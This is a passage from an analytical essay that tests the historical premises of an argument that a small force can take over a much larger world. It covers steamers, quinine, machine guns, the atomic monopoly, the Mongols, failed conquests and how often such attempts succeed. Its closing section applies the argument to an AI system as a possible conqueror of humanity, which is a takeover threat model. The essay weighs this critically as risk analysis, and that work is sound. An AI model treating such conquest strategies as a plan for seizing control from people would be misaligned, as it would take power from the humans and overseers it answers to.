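He doesn't extend this to the earlier conquests. He attributes the British conquest of India to tactics and organization rather than weapons, and thinks this kind of advantage had reached its limits by the early nineteenth century. The British were defeated in Afghanistan, the French suffered heavy losses conquering Algeria, and many attempts to enter sub-Saharan Africa failed.

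Rivers were one of the obstacles, because a large sailing warship needed deep water and a favourable wind, so its guns were of little use far inland. The *Nemesis* was 184 feet long but needed only six feet of water, and its engines could drive it against the current. It carried two heavy guns, several light ones and a rocket launcher. In March 1841 it led a few other British vessels up a shallow passage between Macao and Canton that the Chinese had thought foreigners could not use. In three days the British destroyed nine war junks and captured six forts and 105 guns, and three of their men were wounded.

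Steam explains less of the British victory a few weeks earlier at the Bogue, the fortified strait below Canton. The British took the forts with five men wounded, while more than 500 Chinese were killed or wounded, but most of the British firepower came from sailing ships of a kind that European navies had used for generations. Steam had its greatest effect in 1842, when steamers towed the fleet up the Yangzi to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal. From there the British could cut off the grain boats that fed Beijing, and the Qing government made peace within weeks.

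In Africa, steam was not enough by itself. Macgregor Laird took two steamers up the Niger in 1832 with 48 Europeans, and only nine survived. Most of the others died of fever. In 1841 the British government sent three more steamers with about 150 Europeans, and more than 40 of them died. In 1854 William Baikie took a steamer up the same river with twelve Europeans. They took quinine every day, and all twelve survived. At the 1841 death rate, the chance of all twelve surviving would have been only about one in fifty.

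Europeans had used the bark that contains quinine since the seventeenth century, and French chemists isolated the drug in 1820. Baikie's voyage was new in having healthy men take it regularly to prevent malaria. Before then, Europeans could trade and keep forts on the African coast, but they could rarely keep an army alive in the interior long enough to conquer anything. In its review of Headrick's book, the global history website Connections points out that such medicines became useful for empire once factories could supply them in quantity.

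A soldier with a muzzle-loading musket had to stand up and push powder and ball down the barrel. With a breech-loading rifle, he could quickly load a cartridge at the back while lying behind cover. CCCOnline's *Technology*, a chapter of a college textbook, says that breech-loaders came into wide use in the 1860s and were accurate at almost half a mile. In the 1880s Hiram Maxim built a machine gun that used each shot's recoil to load and fire the next. According to Arab News, about 700 Europeans working for Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company used machine guns to defeat 5,000 Ndebele warriors in 1893. Many of the Ndebele had rifles.

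### Omdurman, 2 September 1898

The battle of Omdurman is the usual example of what these weapons could do. The British general Herbert Kitchener had marched up the Nile to destroy the Mahdist state, an Islamic state that had ruled most of Sudan since the 1880s. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* counts 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers in his army, with 44 guns and 20 Maxims on land and 36 guns and 24 Maxims on ten river steamers. The Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, had up to 50,000 men, most of them with spears, swords or outdated rifles.

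Winston Churchill, who was there as a young cavalry officer, writes in *The River War* that about 14,000 of the Khalifa's men advanced across an open plain towards Kitchener's camp. The British battalions had new magazine rifles, which held several cartridges at once, and stopped the attackers about 800 yards away. Kitchener's Sudanese battalions had the Martini-Henry, an older single-shot breech-loader, and the attackers facing them came within 300 yards. By eight in the morning more than 2,000 Mahdists were dead. Kitchener's army had taken about 150 casualties, not counting a few officers.

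Some 10,000 to 12,000 of the Khalifa's men died that day, and thousands more were wounded. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives Kitchener's losses as 48 dead and 434 wounded. Although Kitchener's side was outnumbered, at least 200 Mahdists died for each man it lost.

Churchill thought the Khalifa's plan was ingenious apart from its "extraordinary miscalculation of the power of modern weapons". The Khalifa held back his best troops, hoping to surround Kitchener's army after it left its defences. Churchill doubted that the plan could have succeeded even if carried out perfectly. But his account also gives reasons not to credit the weapons with everything. When Kitchener's camel troops fought in rocky hills to the north, the Mahdists moved faster on foot than the camels could and nearly cut them off, until a gunboat opened fire from the river. Kitchener's generals were happy to fight any number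 of men on the plain, but not among houses, so after the Mahdists' first attack failed, he hurried to occupy the city before they could get back to it.

### Isandlwana and Adwa

Nineteen years before Omdurman, a British force with Martini-Henry rifles lost to a Zulu army that carried mostly spears and shields, along with some old firearms. In January 1879 Lord Chelmsford invaded the Zulu kingdom, left about 1,800 men in a camp below a hill called Isandlwana, and took the rest of his column to look for the enemy. The Zulu army, about 20,000 strong, had slipped past him. It attacked the camp with a strong centre while two wings ran round the sides, and killed about 1,300 of the defenders, losing at least 1,000 of its own men.

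Chelmsford's officers had not fortified the camp at Isandlwana, and their firing line was too long and thin to stop an attack from several directions. That July, Chelmsford formed about 5,000 men with the same rifle into a tight square at Ulundi, the Zulu capital. They broke the Zulu army in under an hour, and about a dozen of them died. The rifle gave the British an enormous advantage in close formation on open ground, but at Isandlwana the Zulus' speed and discipline had kept the British from using it that way.

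At Adwa in northern Ethiopia, on 1 March 1896, the two sides were much closer in equipment. The emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, including the Italians, who later invaded his country. He brought perhaps 100,000 men. The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, had fewer than 18,000, many of them Eritreans, and sent them forward at night in separate columns with a poor map. The columns lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians destroyed them one by one. About 6,000 of Baratieri's soldiers died, and probably at least 4,000 Ethiopians. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that autumn.

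Menelik had got his weapons by trade, which makes them imported techniques in this report's terms. His success suggests that an invention gives a decisive advantage only while its owners can keep others from buying it. The textbook says Europeans and Americans had a monopoly on machine guns for a few decades. Headrick similarly writes that around 1900 non-Western peoples acquired modern weapons and learned to use them. He thinks aircraft then promised to restore the lead that Western armies were losing on the ground. Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935 with bombers and mustard gas, and took the capital in seven months.

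Aircraft fulfilled that promise only briefly. After the Second World War, France, the United States and the Soviet Union controlled the air over countries where insurgents defeated them on the ground. Headrick concludes that greater power over nature does not necessarily bring power over people with simpler technology. Princeton University Press's summary of his book, *Power over Peoples*, gives two reasons. A technology may work only in a particular environment, and the people under attack may respond in ways the attackers did not expect.

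### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of an advantage that came from a discovery. Nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split until December 1938. Less than seven years later, the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. If a single invention can give its owner control of the world, the United States should have had a good chance to take control in those four years.

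The Americans had few atomic bombs at first. By later official counts, they had nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in 1948. Crews needed days to assemble each one, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union kept a large army in central Europe.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon reported on what the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would achieve. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and would not seriously hinder Soviet armies from overrunning Western Europe. Soviet leaders acted as if they were not very frightened of an atomic attack. They blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when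 only the United States had atomic bombs, and kept the blockade up for almost a year.

American leaders also probably did not want to rule the world, and voters probably would not have supported a war for that purpose just after the Second World War. In 1946 the US government proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. A few people outside government, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war while it still could. Headrick's general view is that states with a new form of power are tempted to use it, but he mentions the nuclear powers' restraint since 1945 as an exception.

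We can't tell whether the United States failed to gain control because it couldn't or because it didn't try. The Harmon report suggests that it couldn't, at least until 1949. By the mid-1950s the United States had more than 2,000 bombs, and if its monopoly had lasted until then, its threats would have been much harder to resist. But the Soviet Union had spies in the American project from early on, and in 1949 it tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, before the United States had built a large enough arsenal.

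### The Mongols and the fall of France

The Mongols built the largest land empire in history with old weapons. Steppe peoples had fought on horseback with powerful composite bows for well over a thousand years before Chinggis (Genghis) Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206. Earlier steppe peoples had often raided China and sometimes conquered parts of it, but none had matched the conquests of Chinggis and his heirs, which stretched from Korea to Iran and Russia within about fifty years.

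Chinggis changed how the army was organized. He divided his people into units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand, mixed men from different tribes in many of them, and chose commanders for their loyalty and ability rather than their birth. A defeated tribe could not easily rebel if its men were serving in several units under officers from elsewhere. These units could separate for weeks, cross hundreds of miles and meet again to attack together. Steppe armies had long been organized in units of ten, so even this was largely an existing method that Chinggis applied more thoroughly than his predecessors.

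Horse archers could not take walled cities, so the Mongols used engineers from the peoples they had conquered, first from northern China and later from the Islamic world. In the early 1270s Chinggis's grandson Khubilai brought two engineers from Iran to the siege of Xiangyang in central China, where they built a heavier kind of stone-throwing machine than the defenders had seen. The city surrendered in 1273. The Mongols could use each conquest to make the next one easier, as the Company did with its sepoys.

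Andrade (2016), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, describes the wars among the Mongols and the states of what is now China as one of the fastest periods of military innovation in history, in which guns developed out of earlier gunpowder weapons. The Mongols' opponents had much of this new technology. In 1232 the defenders of Kaifeng used iron bombs and fire-lances, tubes that shot flame at close range, but they lost the city the next year. The defenders relied more on new weapons than the better-organized Mongols did, although the Mongols adopted gunpowder too.

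The German defeat of France in 1940 is a more recent example, and the two sides' equipment is better documented. Germany had about 2,500 tanks in the campaign and the Allies had more than 3,000. Some French models had thicker armour and better guns than any German tank. But almost every German tank had a radio, while many French ones had none. The commander of a typical French tank also had to load and fire the gun while looking for the enemy and directing his crew. German commanders usually had someone else to handle the gun, so they could watch the battle and move together.

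The German army put its tanks in ten armoured divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers, and could call in aircraft to support them. The French had scattered many of their tanks among the infantry. On 10 May Germany attacked through the Low Countries, as the French expected, but sent seven of the armoured divisions by an unexpected route through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. The divisions crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the English Channel a week later. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

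Both armies were familiar with radios, tanks and dive-bombers, and French officers had read German writing on armoured warfare. The plan was still a gamble. German vehicles jammed the roads through the Ardennes for days, and Allied bombers might have done terrible damage if they had come in time. Germany's victory supports the claim that organization can defeat an opponent with equal weapons. But Germany was a large state, so its victory is not evidence that a few hundred or a few thousand people could do the same.

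### Hoffman's tournament

Weapons can also become a little better every few years without any great discovery. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), the economic historian Philip Hoffman uses this slow improvement to explain European conquests before the Industrial Revolution. Gunpowder came from China, and armies across Eurasia used it expertly, yet he thinks Europeans dominated the technology by the 1700s. Hoffman argues that the usual explanation, constant war among European states, is not enough, because many other states were always at war too. He built a model to work out when constant war leads to better weapons.

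In his model two rulers can fight for a prize worth *P*, which may be land, trade or glory. A ruler who decides to fight pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army or navy. He then chooses how many units of military resources to put into the war. The first ruler uses *z*₁ units at a cost of *c*₁ each, and the second uses *z*₂ units at *c*₂ each. A ruler who supplies 60 per cent of the resources has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the first ruler's expected gain is

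*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*.

He will keep adding resources until another unit costs as much as it is worth to him. One more unit raises his chance of winning by *z*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)², so he stops when *P* × *z*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₁. By the same reasoning, his rival stops when *P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₂. If we add these two equations, we get *P*/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) = *c*₁ + *c*₂, and therefore

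*z*₁ + *z*₂ = *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

This is the total quantity of resources, such as soldiers and guns, spent on the war. It rises with the value of the prize and falls as those resources become more expensive.

Whether there is a war at all depends on the ruler with the higher costs. Suppose this is the second ruler. He wins with probability *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), and the resources he uses cost him *P* × *c*₁*c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)². After paying for them he can expect to keep *P*/(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)², which has to cover the fixed cost. So he fights only if

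*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)².

Suppose two rulers can fight over a prize worth 100, at a fixed cost of 10 each. If each pays 1 for a unit of resources, they fight when the prize is worth at least 10 × 2² = 40, which it is. Together they use 50 units. Each pays 25 for his half, has an even chance of winning, and expects to gain 15 (50 − 25 − 10). If the second ruler instead has to pay 3 per unit because he is bad at collecting taxes, the prize would have to be worth 10 × 4² = 160 for him to fight. It is worth only 100, so he gives way and his rival takes it without a war.

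In the model, each unit of resources that two rulers use in war gives them another chance to find an improvement, such as a better way to cast a cannon or drill a company, and both rulers can copy the best one before the next war. Evenly matched rulers who fight often over valuable prizes therefore learn quickly, while a dominant ruler whose neighbours dare not fight him learns very little. Learning also requires a technology with room to improve. Scheidel (2017) explains in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a review of Hoffman's later book, that gunpowder weapons had such room, while older ways of fighting were already close to their best form.

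A weapon that becomes 1 per cent more effective each year will be about twelve times as effective after 250 years, although nobody who used it would have noticed a revolution. Hoffman found from evidence on rates of fire and arms prices that European weapons improved much faster than the European economy as a whole.

Hoffman argues that only Europe met all the conditions for long. According to another review of the book, Daudin's *Why did Europe conquer the World?* (2016), he thinks that wars against nomads distracted China, Russia and the Ottomans from gunpowder, that Japan had a long peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, and that India's warring rulers could not raise enough money. In the nineteenth century, European states fought one another less, but by then they could improve weapons through research instead of war.

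If Hoffman is right, Cortés's men could have invented nothing themselves and still depended heavily on earlier invention. European smiths, gunners and shipbuilders had made many small improvements over generations of war within Europe. Rivals copied these improvements, so no one in Europe kept a lead for long. Europeans gained a lasting lead only over people who had taken no part in that competition. The premise that Cortés's men used "tools and methods already in use at home" is then correct, but we can infer little from it about how much invention had gone into those tools.

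### Andrade's criticism

Andrade accepts that war drives innovation but doubts most of the rest of Hoffman's argument. He objects that Hoffman leaves out much of the fighting inside China, including wars against rebels and pirates. These wars were enormous, and Chinese guns improved quickly when the fighting was most frequent. He also disputes the claim that guns were of little use against nomads, pointing out that Chinese armies used them against mounted enemies for centuries and designed shorter, faster-firing guns for the purpose.

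Hoffman's claim that guns were cheaper in Europe relies on two prices for China, both from a single northern Chinese source written during a war, when guns were scarce. Andrade thinks southern foundries probably made guns more cheaply. He also doubts that large states were slow to spread new weapons. Chinese officials captured Portuguese guns in the south in 1522 and sent them 1,500 miles to Beijing, where craftsmen were making similar ones the following year.

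Andrade argues that China led Europe in gunpowder weapons or kept pace with it until the late seventeenth century, except for a gap of about fifty years around 1500. China fell far behind only between about 1760 and 1839, when the Qing dynasty had no serious rivals and fought few wars. If he is right, the British sent the *Nemesis* against China at an unusually good time, and they won easily partly because of their inventions and partly because the Qing had had little reason for decades to improve their own forces.

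His evidence badly weakens Hoffman's explanation of why China fell behind, but the long Qing peace fits the logic of the model rather well, because a ruler whom nobody dares to fight has no wars to learn from. Other reviewers have smaller complaints. Scheidel thinks Hoffman underrates geography, since Western Europe was farther from the steppe and its horsemen than the other regions he compares. Eloranta (2016), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, thinks Hoffman says too little about cheap loans, which would matter for the Company's wars in India. Daudin finds the formal model a distraction, because its rulers all want the same prize, while Hoffman's history shows that European kings valued glory more than other rulers did. Sharman, however, rejects Hoffman's starting point, that constant war had given early modern Europeans a military lead.

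### Sorting the cases

The second premise is false as a general rule, because Europeans could not have conquered most of Africa as quickly and cheaply as they did without recent inventions. The weaker claim that invention is not always necessary clearly holds. Several of the largest conquests in history relied mainly on organization, and in two of the cases above, people with older or purchased weapons defeated armies from industrial countries.

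Inventions mostly served large states, which had the factories to make them and the money to buy them. The main exception is the British South Africa Company, whose 700 men used Maxim guns to beat a much larger army in 1893. Like Cortés, they had not invented their weapons. A small party can use someone else's invention, as long as it gets it before its opponents do.

The table below sorts the cases by what the losing side most lacked. Several could go in more than one group, and the last column gives the main reason for doubt.

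| Main source of the lead | Case | What gave the lead | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Britain in China, 1839–1842 | Steamers that could fight on rivers | Sailing warships; the long Qing peace |
| Invention | Europeans in inland Africa after 1854 | Daily quinine, then breech-loaders and machine guns | African soldiers in European service |
| Invention | Omdurman, 1898 | Magazine rifles and machine guns | Open ground; Egyptian and Sudanese troops |
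| Invention | The United States, 1945–1949 | The atomic bomb | Too few bombs and too little time for world control |
| Invention and organization | The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean | Heavy guns on ocean-going ships; forts and passes | Local allies; rulers with little interest in the sea |
| Imported technique | Cortés in Mexico | Steel, horses and brigantines | Indigenous armies; smallpox |
| Imported technique | Pizarro in Peru | Steel, horses and practised hostage-taking | Civil war; Andean allies |
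| Organization | The East India Company in India | Revenue, credit and paid soldiers | European drill, at first; British sea power |
| Organization | The Mongols | Command structure and mobility | Engineers from conquered peoples |
| Organization | The Zulus at Isandlwana, 1879 | Speed, discipline and encirclement | Numbers; an unfortified British camp |
| Organization | Ethiopia at Adwa, 1896 | A united army that met scattered columns | Numbers; rifles bought from Europeans |
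| Organization | Germany against France, 1940 | Massed armour and radio command | Surprise in the Ardennes |

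## Failed conquests and the problem of selected cases

Every conquest in Kokotajlo's 2020 essay succeeded. One success is enough to show that something is possible, but selected cases like these can't show how often it happens, because nobody has counted the failures.

Kokotajlo had predicted a third such conqueror, and said in his talk that he found Albuquerque after 20 minutes of searching. The prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence for his argument, but it would probably have come true even if most expeditions failed. If 30 European expeditions had set out against much larger opponents in those decades, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, there would still be about a 59 per cent chance that three or more succeeded. Encyclopedias describe the successful expeditions at length.

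He also denied that the conquistadors had many failures to weigh against their successes. He wrote that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that the Portuguese had no second Indian Ocean where they might have failed. Asked at the talk about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly had. On this account, the failures were mostly expeditions with nothing to conquer, so they are little evidence of how a small force does against a large opponent. Some failures were like this, but in many others the people under attack won.

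The surviving records also favour success, partly because an expedition that lost everyone left no report. *Los conquistadores* (Restall and Fernández-Armesto, 2013) describes the conquistadors as armed entrepreneurs who raised their own money and men and then had to report to the king. They used these reports to ask for offices and pensions, so they played up their own victories and barely mentioned the Africans and Indigenous people who fought beside them. According to SuperSummary, Restall thinks they also declared conquests complete too early, because the crown might imprison a man who had not fulfilled his contract.

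### Narváez in Florida

Pánfilo de Narváez is a close comparison for Cortés. Both men had helped conquer Cuba, and Narváez commanded the army sent to arrest Cortés in 1520. Cortés defeated him and took over his army. In 1528 Narváez tried to conquer Florida with a force about as large as the one Cortés had landed in Mexico.

EBSCO's *Narváez's and Cabeza de Vaca's Expeditions* says Narváez lost 140 men to desertion in Santo Domingo, and 60 men and 20 horses to a hurricane off Cuba. He landed in April 1528 and sent his ships ahead to find a port, although his treasurer, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, objected. The 300 people he kept on shore never saw the ships again. They had no translators. Sarasota Magazine's *Brutal Journey* (2006) says they held gold and corn up to their captives' faces, and the captives pointed north to a place they called Apalachee.

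The Apalachee were powerful and well organized, but they had no gold, and they fought the Spanish. After months of battles and illness, 242 men reached the coast, according to CNM's *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*, a chapter of a college textbook. They ate their horses, melted down their metal for tools and put to sea on five rafts. A storm off Texas left about 80 alive, of whom 15 lived until spring. WUWF's *Florida's First Encounters* (2023) says four men reached Mexico City after eight years and 2,000 miles. One was Cabeza de Vaca, whose account is the main source for what happened.

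Narváez had steel, horses and long experience in the Caribbean, but he lacked a rich target, a supply line by sea, and allies. Without interpreters, he could hardly find out who might want to ally with him, whereas Cortés had interpreters before he met the Totonacs.

The career of Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada makes it even harder to attribute success to experience. In 1536 he set out into what is now Colombia with about 800 Spaniards. Hunger and disease killed three-quarters of them within a year. The remaining 197 reached the highland valleys of the Muisca, where they collected 200,000 pesos of gold and nearly 2,000 emeralds. In 1569, with thirty more years of experience, he led another expedition, which found no society like the Muisca and lost almost 500 Spaniards and 1,500 Indigenous people.

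### Peoples without a capital to capture

Pedro de Valdivia, one of Pizarro's officers, founded Santiago de Chile in 1541 and pushed south into the country of the Mapuche, whom the Incas had failed to conquer. In December 1553 a Mapuche army under Lautaro trapped him at Tucapel and killed him and all of the roughly fifty Spaniards with him. According to Spanish chroniclers, Lautaro had looked after Valdivia's horses while he was a captive. He sent his men forward in successive groups, so each fresh group met horses that were more tired.

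The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557, but the war went on. The Mapuche lived in scattered communities that chose leaders for each campaign, so nobody could surrender on behalf of the rest. In December 1598 they surprised and killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who as a young captain had captured Túpac Amaru, the last Inca ruler. Over the next six years the Spaniards lost all seven of their towns south of the Biobío river. The Mapuche now had their own cavalry, and they stayed independent until the Chilean army conquered them in the 1880s.

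In northern Mexico the Spaniards gave up on conquest and made peace by supplying goods. They had found silver at Zacatecas in 1546, and the peoples they called Chichimecas, most of whom lived by hunting and gathering, raided the wagons on the road to the mines. The Chichimecas had no common ruler to seize and few stores to capture. Decades of Spanish forts, patrols and slave raids made the fighting worse. From the mid-1580s viceroys withdrew many of the soldiers and supplied food, clothing and tools instead, and in 1591 some 400 Tlaxcalan families moved north to settle among the Chichimecas. The war soon died down, and Spain got the safe road to its silver that it had failed to win by force.

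The Itza Maya had a king and a capital, on an island in a lake in northern Guatemala. Cortés passed through in 1525 without conquering them. The Itza had no gold or silver, and the forest around them was hard to cross and had little food for an army. Spaniards in Yucatán needed three campaigns over about twenty years to control just the north-west of the peninsula. Conquering the Itza was not worth the effort until officials wanted a road between Yucatán and Guatemala. In 1697 Martín de Ursúa built a galley on the lake shore and took the island in a morning.

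### Defeats by states in Asia and Africa

Ming China had a ruler, great wealth and a single chain of command, but the Portuguese could not reach the ruler or surprise his officials. The exiled sultan of Malacca had sent envoys to tell the Ming court how Albuquerque had taken his city. In 1521 a Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese from Tunmen, near the mouth of the Pearl River, and another beat them the next year. The Portuguese also had no local prince to ally with, because they were fighting over one province of a united empire. In 1586 Spanish colonists in Manila asked their king for 10,000 to 12,000 men to conquer China, but he never sent them. Counting only attempted conquests leaves out plans like this one and so probably makes conquest look easier than it was.

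In 1594 the Portuguese invaded Kandy, a kingdom in the highlands of Sri Lanka, with a mostly Sinhalese army. They brought a baptized princess and meant to rule through her, much as Pizarro had ruled through Manco. When the Portuguese killed the Sinhalese commander on suspicion of plotting with the enemy, his men deserted, and the Kandyans destroyed the rest of the army in the forest. The Kandyan leader had once fought for the Portuguese and knew their methods. The Kandyans destroyed another Portuguese army in 1630, again after its Sinhalese troops changed sides.

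King Sebastian of Portugal landed in Morocco in 1578 with about 17,000 men and an ally, a deposed sultan who promised that Moroccans would rise to support him. Few did. The reigning sultan met them at Alcácer Quibir with a larger army that had its own cannon and handguns. Sebastian died along with perhaps 8,000 of his men, and the Moroccans captured nearly all the others. Because Sebastian led a royal army, his defeat is weak evidence about small parties, but it does show how Portuguese soldiers fared without surprise, willing allies or a lead in weapons.

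The Dutch East India Company had ruled part of Taiwan for almost four decades when Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander and merchant prince, landed with about 25,000 men in April 1661. A Dutch captain led 240 musketeers against several thousand of Zheng's soldiers, expecting them to run at the first volley. Zheng's soldiers held their ground, and the captain and about half of his men died. Indigenous villages that had accepted Dutch rule quickly switched their allegiance to Zheng, and the Dutch fort surrendered in February 1662 after a nine-month siege.

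The British lost an army in Afghanistan even though they held the country's former ruler. They occupied Kabul in 1839 and replaced Dost Mohammad with a king of their choosing. Dost Mohammad surrendered to them in 1840, but the people of Kabul revolted a year later. The British had cut their payments to the chiefs who controlled the mountain passes, and those chiefs had never needed Dost Mohammad's permission to fight. In January 1842 about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers left the city. Afghans firing from the slopes killed or captured nearly all of them within a week. A new British army took Kabul that autumn, burned its bazaar and left, because holding the country would have cost far more than it yielded.

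### Why some empires fell faster than scattered peoples

In Mexico and Peru the Spaniards took over working empires, but scattered peoples had no empire to take over. Suppose a conqueror wants to control 100 communities. If each is independent and needs a garrison of 20, the conqueror needs 2,000 soldiers. If they all obey one ruler, and the conqueror controls that ruler, he may at first need only enough soldiers to guard one palace.

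Central government was not enough to make a state vulnerable, however. Ming China was at least as centralized as the Inca Empire, and Kandy and Morocco both had kings. Pizarro also needed access to Atahualpa and a divided Inca nobility. Central government was not always necessary, either. Restall and Fernández-Armesto stress that the Muisca had no central state, but Jiménez de Quesada set their chiefs against one another and lived off their farms for two years without losing a Spaniard in battle. The Muisca still obeyed the chiefs of their own valleys, so each chief was worth winning over or capturing.

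A small force therefore seems to have conquered most easily where it could take over an existing authority, large or small, and where some of that authority's subjects wanted a different ruler. The Spaniards found both conditions in Peru and neither among the Chichimecas. But this explanation is fitted to about a dozen cases whose results we already know. With four or five possible missing factors to choose from, we could explain almost any defeat.

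### Māori and Japanese adaptation

Some peoples had time to acquire European weapons and adapt to them. In the decades before Britain claimed New Zealand in 1840, Māori bought large numbers of muskets from visiting ships. They first used the muskets against one another, in wars that killed many thousands of people. They then rebuilt their *pā*, or fortified villages, with trenches and underground shelters that protected the defenders from artillery. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori withstood a heavy bombardment and then repelled an assault by part of a British force of 1,700, killing or wounding more than a hundred.

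Māori still lost their independence. Britain and the settlers had far more soldiers and could replace their losses, and the colonial government confiscated huge areas of land. But because Māori could make war expensive, they had a better bargaining position than most peoples Britain colonized.

Japan kept its independence. When the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to demand trade, the shogun's government already knew from Dutch merchants at Nagasaki what British steamers had done to China, and it had more than a month's warning that Perry was coming. It gave way and signed unequal treaties. In 1863 and 1864 Western warships bombarded Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that had resisted them. The domains' leaders then bought Western arms and overthrew the shogun in 1868. The new government sent many of its most senior men abroad for nearly two years, on the Iwakura Mission. *To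 Adopt a Small or Large State Mentality* describes them as looking for institutions that could centralize a divided country. By 1905 Japan had defeated both China and Russia.

One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay argued that Japan, though as far behind technically as the Aztecs, succeeded because it was not behind in cunning or experience. Japan's rulers were better informed than Moctezuma or Atahualpa. They also had about fifteen years between Perry's arrival and the new government, and they faced powers that mainly wanted trade. China had as much information and more time, but made less use of both. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) attributes the difference partly to leaders' willingness to adopt foreign practices and to the unity of the elite. Japan is a selected case too, since Mysore also copied European drill and centralized its taxes, but the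 East India Company still conquered it.

### Zabel on what the weaker side should do

Claire Zabel, a grant-maker who has worked on AI risk, compares the Mexica with the Māori and Aboriginal Australians in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*. She wrote as a layperson, after reading a historical novel about the Mexica and some history of the other two peoples. She asked what the weaker side should have done, but could not tell even with centuries of hindsight.

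If Moctezuma had killed Cortés on the road, he might have gained time to learn about Spain, or he might have brought on a worse invasion. Longer resistance might have preserved some independence but caused terrible losses. He could also have fought well in a few skirmishes to make himself a more valuable ally and then offered peace, but that too might have provoked reprisals. Tlaxcala's early alliance with the Spanish won it relief from tribute and the right to bear arms. Zabel could not tell whether everyone might have gained this way, or whether Tlaxcala gained only because its neighbours lost.

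A reader replied that a quick alliance looked like a sound strategy, because the Spaniards were legalistic and mostly wanted trade and recognition of their king. Zabel answered that they wanted gold and forced labour much more than trade, and that the Mexica could not easily have known what a renegade like Cortés wanted. Zabel's argument is stronger. Cortés valued Tlaxcala because he needed help against Tenochtitlan, and Tenochtitlan had no comparable help to offer him. If every city had offered him an alliance at once, each offer would have been worth less.

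Zabel drew somewhat clearer lessons from comparing Māori with Aboriginal Australians. Māori had firearms, larger forces and chiefs who could negotiate, and in 1840 many of those chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which recognized some of their rights to land. The British treated Australia as land belonging to nobody. They had also settled it about fifty years before the treaty, when no humanitarian movement in Britain had yet made such treatment embarrassing. Zabel concludes that a weaker people does better if it adopts the newcomers' technology quickly, coordinates well, and shows without violence that it could cause the newcomers real trouble. She thinks learning the newcomers' language, politics and divisions is one of the most reliable steps.

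Her advice on coordination is hard to reconcile with Peru, where a well-coordinated empire stalled once Pizarro held its ruler. The Māori had many chiefs, each able to make an agreement for his own people, so capturing one would not have disarmed the others. That arrangement may be safer than having either one emperor or no leaders, but a people can't adopt it in the few months after foreign ships appear.

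### Three successes out of how many attempts?

If Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque count as three successes, the estimated success rate depends only on the total number of comparable attempts, including theirs.

| Comparable attempts | Successes | Estimated success rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 15–95% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 2–27% |

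The last column treats the attempts as independent and equally difficult, which they weren't, since Pizarro learned from Cortés. Even if they had been, ten attempts would be too few to tell whether such expeditions usually succeeded or hardly ever did.

Kokotajlo's remarks imply several different success rates. A critic brought up Juan Ponce de León, who died after trying to settle Florida in 1521, and said that only a catalogue of every armed expedition could answer the question. Kokotajlo guessed in reply that there had been one or two failures of similar size for each success, a success rate of 33 to 50 per cent. He added that the two greatest American empires had both fallen at the first attempt, which is a rate of 100 per cent. He later guessed that six to twelve parties had been lost, which gives a rate of 14 to 25 per cent if Cortés and Pizarro are counted as the successes. The rates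 could differ this much even if every event were described correctly.

Pizarro can count as one success in one attempt, or one in three if his two earlier voyages count separately. Narváez belongs in the count if we are asking what happens to small parties that set out to conquer. He can be left out if we are asking only about parties that find a rich empire in the middle of a civil war, but the rate then applies only to such empires. Macmillan's *Spanish Adventurers Head North* mentions another failure, the colony that Spanish men and women tried to found in South Carolina in 1526. They were looking for gold, but this was hardly an attempt to overthrow a state. The defeats listed above cannot supply the missing number, because they were also selected by their outcome.

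Kokotajlo concluded only that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large region quickly, which holds at any of the success rates in the table. Even a low rate would have left a state in danger if the attempts kept coming. If ten independent expeditions each have a one-in-ten chance of success, the state has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

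## What carries over to AI and what does not

The fifth premise of the argument from conquest, that AI systems could have a comparable advantage over people, is the only one that can't be tested directly against history. People who cite the conquests disagree about who the new conqueror would be. Some mean an AI system acting for itself, some mean a state or group that controls one, and others mean the companies that build them. The same episode may be good evidence for only some of these dangers.

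### The AI system as conqueror

Kokotajlo's essay puts the AI system itself in the place of Cortés. Used this way, the conquests count against the reassuring belief that a party with a tiny share of the world's resources can't end up in charge of it. They are not evidence that an AI system would want to be in charge. Cortés wanted gold and power, but what an AI system wants, if it wants anything, depends on how people train it.

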